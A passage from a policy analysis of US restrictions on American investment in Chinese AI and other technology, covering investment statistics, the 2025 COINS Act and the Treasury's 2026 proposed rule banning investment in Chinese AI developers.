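The tax proposal works company by company, a method Scissors rejected when he called the Entity List unsuitable for China. The Commission evidently saw no conflict in defining bans by sector and taxes by list. It did not explain how the change would work for an index fund with a small holding in a listed company. Someone would have to separate that company's share of the fund's gains from the rest.

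### How much American money is involved

The Commission also asked for better investment figures, though this was not one of its top ten recommendations. Official statistics often record an investment in the place where the recipient is legally registered. Many Chinese companies raise money through entities in the Cayman Islands, so money meant for a business in Beijing can appear as investment in the Caribbean. The Commission wanted figures on a "nationality basis", which assign the money to the country where it ends up.

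Under the proposal, the Treasury would publish these figures for portfolio investment by sector every year and update the total every quarter. The Commerce Department would publish more detailed sector figures for direct investment, meaning new operations or substantial stakes in existing companies. It would also study how to trace direct investment that passes through tax havens.

Scissors's testimony shows how large the distortion can be. The Treasury's monthly data put American holdings of securities in the Cayman Islands at $2.56 trillion at the end of 2022. He thought the true figure was close to zero, since the islands are only a stop on the way to somewhere else. Using estimates by Federal Reserve economists that trace the money to its destination, he gave these totals for China and Hong Kong:

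| Type of investment | Date | American holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 2016 | $516 billion |
| Portfolio | 2020 | $1.4 trillion |
| Portfolio | 2021 | $1.17 trillion |
| Portfolio | 2022 | $910 billion |
| Direct | End of 2022 | $215 billion, of which $126 billion in mainland China |

The Commerce Department's figure for direct investment in China may be too low, because the nearly $700 billion of recorded American direct investment in Caribbean islands could include money for China. Portfolio holdings still appear considerably larger, so Scissors thought it was a mistake for policymakers to concentrate on direct investment.

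These totals show very little about investment in AI. The published categories for direct investment are broad. "Computers and electronic products" accounted for just over $17 billion in mainland China, and wholesale trade for nearly $19 billion. The Treasury published no sector breakdown for portfolio investment. Scissors asked whether the large inflows from 2017 to 2020 had gone to "surveillance or shoes", and nobody could answer from the official data.

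Private deals are more relevant to the AI start-ups that the 2024 rule targets. Bauerle Danzman found that the United States was the primary overseas investor in China, mostly through venture capital, but the volume had declined substantially in recent years. Her data come from PitchBook, a commercial database with gaps, so the trend is more reliable than any exact total. She described the decline in May 2024, before the rule was issued, so the rule cannot have caused it, although the 2023 order may have discouraged some investors in advance. Because investment has fallen, new bans would cost American investors less but would also deprive Chinese companies of less money.

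None of these figures measures how much difference American investment made to a Chinese AI company. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar companies with and without American backers, and separate the effect of the money from that of the advice. Successful investors pick promising companies, so a start-up that thrived after an American firm invested might have thrived anyway. Scissors acknowledged that the benefits of restrictions were "potential" while the costs were "definite".

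He thought the costs would be small. He estimated that investors would have lost not much more than $3 billion a year if a ban had blocked half of the growth in portfolio investment between 2017 and 2020 and they had earned three percentage points less elsewhere. His own totals suggest a higher number. Holdings grew by about $880 billion from 2016 to 2020, and three percent of half that amount is roughly $13 billion a year. He may still be right that the costs would be small, since Chinese shares had performed badly for years and investors who stayed out might have lost nothing. The Shanghai index was lower in April 2024 than in January 2010, while the S&P 500 had risen from 1,100 to 5,000.

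### Whether passive investment matters

The usual argument for exempting passive investment is that an index fund gives a Chinese company no expertise. Scissors partly agreed, writing that a dollar of portfolio investment is "certainly less valuable" than a dollar of direct investment, for example as a channel for technology. But he argued that portfolio investment is much larger, that money helps a company even without advice, and that the government should not exempt the largest flow without knowing where it goes.

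The size of American holdings, however, is a poor guide to how much money Chinese companies received. When a fund buys existing shares on an exchange, the money goes to the previous owner. The company receives money only when it sells new shares, though it can also benefit indirectly if demand keeps its share price high and lets it raise money more cheaply later. The value of holdings also changes with share prices. Scissors acknowledged that Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, lost $570 billion in market value after its 2020 peak. That decline reduced the value of American holdings without anyone withdrawing money.

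He nevertheless believed that investors had moved large sums in and out. From the end of 2016 to the end of 2020, American holdings grew by 166 percent while the Shanghai index rose by barely 10 percent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the index excludes some of the Chinese companies most popular with Americans, such as Alibaba, that are listed in New York and Hong Kong.

Given this uncertainty, asking for information before any ban seems reasonable. The figures the Commission requested would show whether American funds held much of China's AI industry. They would be more useful if they separated purchases of new shares from trades in existing ones, but the Commission did not request that breakdown.

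### Whether other investors would step in

American business groups worried instead that foreign investors would replace American ones. In comments on the executive order in September 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Treasury not to add technologies or widen the program until key allies had compatible rules of similar breadth. Commenting on the draft rule a year later, the Chamber called the program the first attempt by a Western democracy to control outbound investment for national security reasons, and warned that it could hurt American companies competing against unrestricted foreign rivals. The Chamber represents the businesses that would bear the cost, but the Commission largely shared its concern, acknowledging in Chapter 6 that difficulty getting allies to agree can undercut American policy and put American companies at a disadvantage.

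One of the two main replies is that American investors are hard to replace. If the United States is the primary overseas investor, other foreign funds would have to invest much more to fill the gap, and they might not offer the same contacts or experience. This reply is stronger for venture capital than for listed shares, where it matters little who the buyer is. It also leaves out Chinese investors and the Chinese state, which can finance AI companies without foreign help.

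The other reply is that one country has to act first. The Commission noted that other members of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, were exploring investment screening. Kilcrease wanted to align the rules with partners, which would favour a short list of technologies that several governments could accept. But Wessel told the hearing that he did not want the United States "to wait for laggards to come along", and none of the bans in the recommendation that followed in November depends on what allies do.

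## The 2025 law and the rule proposed in 2026

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, wrote the Treasury's program into law on 18 December 2025, thirteen months after the Commission asked Congress for a new office. Congress passed it as part of the yearly defense policy bill. The act covers more countries and technologies than the 2024 rule but leaves most technical decisions to the Treasury. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a rule to carry out the act. The rule would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop AI systems of any size and for any purpose, with exceptions such as listed shares.

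### The COINS Act

The 2024 rule rests on emergency powers, but the COINS Act adds the program to the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service says the COINS Act is the first law to set up a specific program restricting outbound investment. A president can no longer end the program just by letting an emergency lapse, although the act's provisions last only seven years. The act also weakens the objection that emergency powers do not cover exports of information, since Congress has now authorised the program directly.

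The 2025 law gave the Treasury fairly broad discretion to change the 2024 rule. The law firm Covington (2025) cited a clause directing the Treasury to "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the rule as necessary. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, noted that the Treasury could revoke the existing technical thresholds, which it later proposed to do for AI.

The act extends the program beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It covers Venezuela only while the country remains under the Maduro regime, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), and the Treasury's proposal leaves Venezuela out. Latham & Watkins called the additions largely symbolic because American sanctions already prohibit most investment in these countries. The additions could matter more if the sanctions were eased. Days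 before the Treasury published its proposal, President Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal, as Wiseman and Tang reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

The act also adds two sectors, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, which can travel at five times the speed of sound. The Treasury decides which activities in each sector to ban and which to make notifiable. It can add more sectors after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment.

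The act also widens the definition of a covered foreign person. It keeps the 2024 rule's ownership test and adds companies "subject to direction or control" of, for example, a Chinese firm or a member of the Chinese Communist Party. A start-up in Singapore with mostly European shareholders could be covered if a contract lets a Chinese company run the business.

A separate part of the act authorises sanctions on certain companies with Chinese ties. These sanctions use the same emergency powers as the earlier bans on military companies' shares, so the government could presumably use the sanctions to stop Americans from buying a listed company's shares. The investment program exempts such purchases. Congress combined the sector restrictions that Scissors favoured with the company-by-company method he rejected.

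The act keeps exceptions for many financial investments, including listed shares and certain venture capital and private equity commitments. It also requires the Treasury to exempt deals below a minimum size. The act authorises but does not require a public database of covered companies, which gives investors part of what the Treasury refused them in 2024. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) also lists a new feedback mechanism and a process, modelled on one CFIUS uses, for finding deals that investors failed to report.

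### What the Treasury proposed

The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or roughly five a month, according to its proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. The figure is weak evidence of how many deals the 2024 rule stopped, because an investor who abandons a prohibited deal has nothing to report.

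The proposed rule keeps the basic division between prohibited and notifiable transactions, but its changes for AI are hard to call modest. The law firm Wiley uses that word for the changes to the covered technologies and countries in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

#### A ban covering every AI system

The proposal would prohibit investment in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", or SI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The term here just means AI, though AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people. Trump prefers the term, and Wiley traces its use in the proposal to an executive order that renamed AI.

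Rhodium Group reports that the proposed definition of an AI system includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial and humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. The 2024 definition was already broad, but a system also had to meet a test of purpose or training compute to be covered. The proposal drops those tests, so it would cover any system that meets the definition.

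The ban's reach would then depend largely on what it means to "develop" a system. If the final rule keeps the Treasury's 2024 distinction between using another firm's model and substantially modifying it, a restaurant chain that buys a booking chatbot would stay outside the ban, but the ban might cover a company that modified a model to build the chatbot.

Rhodium thinks the Treasury dropped the thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. A flat ban would not need updating, and it would also cover companies that the 2024 rule misses because they improve their products by running a model repeatedly instead of training a larger one.

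The drawback is that the ban would cover the purely civilian AI that the Treasury tried to spare in 2024, such as an app that identifies crop diseases. The government would also lose some information, because investors now report deals with Chinese developers of mid-sized models, and those reports would largely stop once the deals became illegal.

#### Companies that move abroad

The proposal would expand "principal place of business", one of the tests of whether a company is Chinese, to include where the company carries out its main business activities, wherever its formal headquarters are. Changing a company's legal home, as Manus did, would therefore do less to keep it outside the investment limits. According to Rhodium, the change would also cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

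The proposal also spells out the act's control test. According to Rhodium, the rule would apply to any company whose management takes direction from a Chinese citizen, company or government body, whether that power comes from voting shares, a contract or something else. This could include a start-up run by a Chinese founder who owns only a small share.

Americans who work for foreign companies already have to avoid directing prohibited deals. Under the proposal, an American executive at a London fund who knowingly directs a notifiable deal would personally have to report it to the Treasury.

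#### Government lists of Chinese companies

The proposal would add two lists to the government lists that already turn some notifiable deals into prohibited ones: the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. Rhodium says that a listed affiliate or subsidiary would be enough to trigger the ban.

The lists would matter less for AI developers than they do now, because the general ban would cover those companies anyway. The lists would make more difference to a maker of ordinary computer chips. An American fund could invest in such a company and file a notice, but not if a subsidiary of the company was on the Defense Department's list.

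#### Biotechnology and chips

Congress did not name biotechnology in the act. In his investment policy of February 2025, Trump had told the Treasury to consider restricting it, and the Treasury used its power to add sectors. Rhodium had expected the Treasury to start by requiring notifications, to learn about the risks, and to ban at most a few activities with clear military uses. Instead, the Treasury proposed a ban on investment in companies that use biological systems to make medicines, vaccines, biofuels, explosives or new materials, among other things. The ban would also cover brain-computer interfaces, gene sequencing technology and laboratory automation.

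The Treasury's reasons include biological weapons, military and surveillance uses, and harm to the security of American supply chains. The concern about supply chains is closer to the Commission's concerns in 2021 than to the reasons Biden gave for his order, and it helps explain why ordinary medicines are on the list.

Drug companies could still license Chinese medicines, as Liu notes in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* (2026). An American company could pay a Chinese laboratory for the rights to a new drug but not buy a stake in the laboratory. The laboratory receives American money either way, so the distinction makes most sense if the Treasury is mainly worried about the help and contacts that come with ownership.

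For semiconductors, the proposal would prohibit investment in companies that make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and some optical components for AI data centres. Investors would have to report deals involving the development or production of any other chip, including testing and assembly.

#### Exceptions and timetable

The proposal would still exempt purchases of listed shares. News reports disagree about how it would treat small deals. Wiseman and Tang wrote that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says that the $50,000 exception removes only the duty to notify, so small prohibited deals would remain illegal. Radar Digital's version fits better with the Treasury's refusal in 2024 to grant a general exemption for small deals.

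Comments on the proposed rule close on 7 December 2026. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the act gives the Treasury 450 days from enactment, until 13 March 2027, to issue a final rule, and the 2024 rule stays in force until the new one replaces it. The new rule would not apply retroactively.

### The Shanghai chatbot under the proposal

The 2024 rule allows the American fund in the earlier example to buy 10 percent of the private chatbot company in Shanghai as long as the fund files a notice. The proposal would bar the purchase because the company develops an AI system.

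The proposal would prohibit the deal even if the chatbot had taken only 10²² operations to train and had no military, surveillance, cybersecurity or robotics use. The 2024 rule's AI provisions would not apply in that case, and the fund would not have to file a notice. The proposal would also prohibit the deal if the company moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept doing most of its business in Shanghai.

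The fund could avoid the ban in two ways. It could complete the purchase before the new rule takes effect, in which case the 2024 rule would still govern the deal. Or, if the company listed its shares in Hong Kong, the fund could buy its 10 percent on the exchange without filing a notice, provided it received no special rights. The proposal would therefore widen the gap between private and listed companies. For a chatbot of this size, it would ban an investment in a private company that now requires only a notice, while buying listed shares would still require no notice.

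### How far the government went towards the Commission's 2024 proposal

The results in this table assume that the Treasury adopts its proposal unchanged.

| Commission's request | COINS Act | 2026 proposed rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated office | Keeps the program at the Treasury | Comes from the existing Office of Investment Security | Not adopted |
| Sector-wide bans, with sectors added over time | Adds two sectors and lets the Treasury add more | Bans investment in all AI developers and much of biotechnology | Partly adopted |
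| Alignment with export controls | Leaves technical limits to the Treasury | Uses some export control categories and lists | Partly adopted |
| Broader notification | Extends the duty to Americans who direct foreign companies' deals | Adds all remaining chip production | Partly adopted |
| Notification of passive investment | Keeps the exception for listed shares | Keeps the exception for listed shares | Not adopted |

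The Treasury's proposed rule comes closest to the Commission's proposal on sector-wide bans. Its AI ban would be at least as broad as anything the Commission clearly asked for, because the Commission never said whether its proposed office would keep the 2024 rule's tests for AI. In semiconductors and high-performance computing, however, some investments would still be allowed if investors notified the Treasury.

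The proposed investment rules match export controls more closely for some technologies than for others. The proposal defines some of the banned biotechnology equipment by its export control classification numbers, which is the kind of link the Commission wanted. In AI, the investment rules may get ahead of export controls. Rhodium is watching whether the Commerce Department will follow the Treasury and drop fixed benchmarks from its own AI rules. In 2024, by contrast, the Commission complained that investment limits lagged behind export controls on chips.

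The new notifications would cover the older "legacy" chips that worried the Commission in 2024. But they would still be limited to the program's sectors, while the Commission wanted reports on investment wherever the government had not banned it.

The Commission made the least progress on passive investment. The exception for listed shares can also cover new shares that a listed company sells to raise money in a follow-on offering. McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* explains that, under the Treasury's current guidance, an American bank that buys such shares as an underwriter can use the exception if they are interchangeable with those already trading. American banks can therefore help a listed Chinese AI company raise new money. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider whether the exemptions for passive investment help China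 develop technology with military uses.

A mainland AI company that lists in Hong Kong can attract American buyers whom the proposed ban would keep out of its private funding rounds. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, includes a chapter titled "Hong Kong: Enabler of China's Global Finance and Technology Ambitions" and another on China's efforts to control the whole range of AI technology, from chips to trained models.

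### Who influenced the law

In the judgement of outside analysts at Rhodium, the House Select Committee on China, a panel set up in 2023 to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party, "catalyzed" the COINS Act. The act's content gives some support to the view that its main ideas came from within Congress. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier bills that would have required notifications, banned investment in key sectors or sanctioned individual Chinese companies, and the act contains all three methods. It leaves out the case-by-case review that the National Critical Capabilities Defense bills proposed.

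The best evidence of the Commission's influence would be an idea in the act that few others had promoted. Congress adopted neither of the Commission's most distinctive requests from 2024, the separate office and the notification of passive investment. The act is a statute and covers more sectors, as the Commission wanted, but others wanted these things too. Scissors, for instance, wanted a durable law, and the addition of biotechnology follows Trump's 2025 policy.

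The Commission may still have had an indirect influence. It had argued for restrictions since 2021, and its hearings gave Congress a public record of arguments about them. Members who had already decided to legislate may have found its reports useful, or the Commission may have taken up ideas already popular in Congress. Casey and Cornyn introduced their bill in 2021, six months before the Commission recommended something similar.

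### Responses to the proposal

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, welcomed the proposal. He told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military-relevant technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". His claim goes further than the Treasury's 2024 argument about expertise and contacts. If Singleton is right, the exception for listed shares is hard to justify.

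Lawyers who advise investors expect the proposal to create more compliance work. Jason Chipman of WilmerHale said that investors would need "more substantial compliance programs", and his firm expects the proposal to affect funds and financial institutions as well. Investors would no longer have to find out how much compute a Chinese start-up had used, but they might have to establish whether a company that makes cars, medical devices or toys is also an AI developer, and who directs its management. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process" towards stricter enforcement.

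MichBio, a Michigan biotechnology trade association, said in *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions* that the restrictions raised questions about international partnerships and financing. Foreign competition is another concern, because European drug companies could keep buying stakes in Chinese laboratories while American ones could not. Rhodium reports that this worries the Treasury itself. Rhodium expects Washington to use trade deals to press its partners to adopt similar controls, and the COINS Act directs the government to coordinate with other countries.

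Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the proposal as a way to stop adversaries from using American investment to develop technologies that threaten national security. He also said it would give investors clarity, according to the Treasury's announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). That is partly true for AI, since a flat ban is easier to understand than a set of compute thresholds, but the tests for who controls a company are less clear.

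Rhodium sees the proposal as a sign that competition over technology will limit President Trump's willingness to make deals with Beijing, and expects it to further strain an "already shaky" truce between the two countries. China is also building up its own controls on outbound investment, so Chinese AI founders who want American money may face obstacles from both governments. Moving to Singapore would do less to satisfy the Treasury, and Beijing might still block a sale of the company after the move, as it did when Meta tried to buy Manus.
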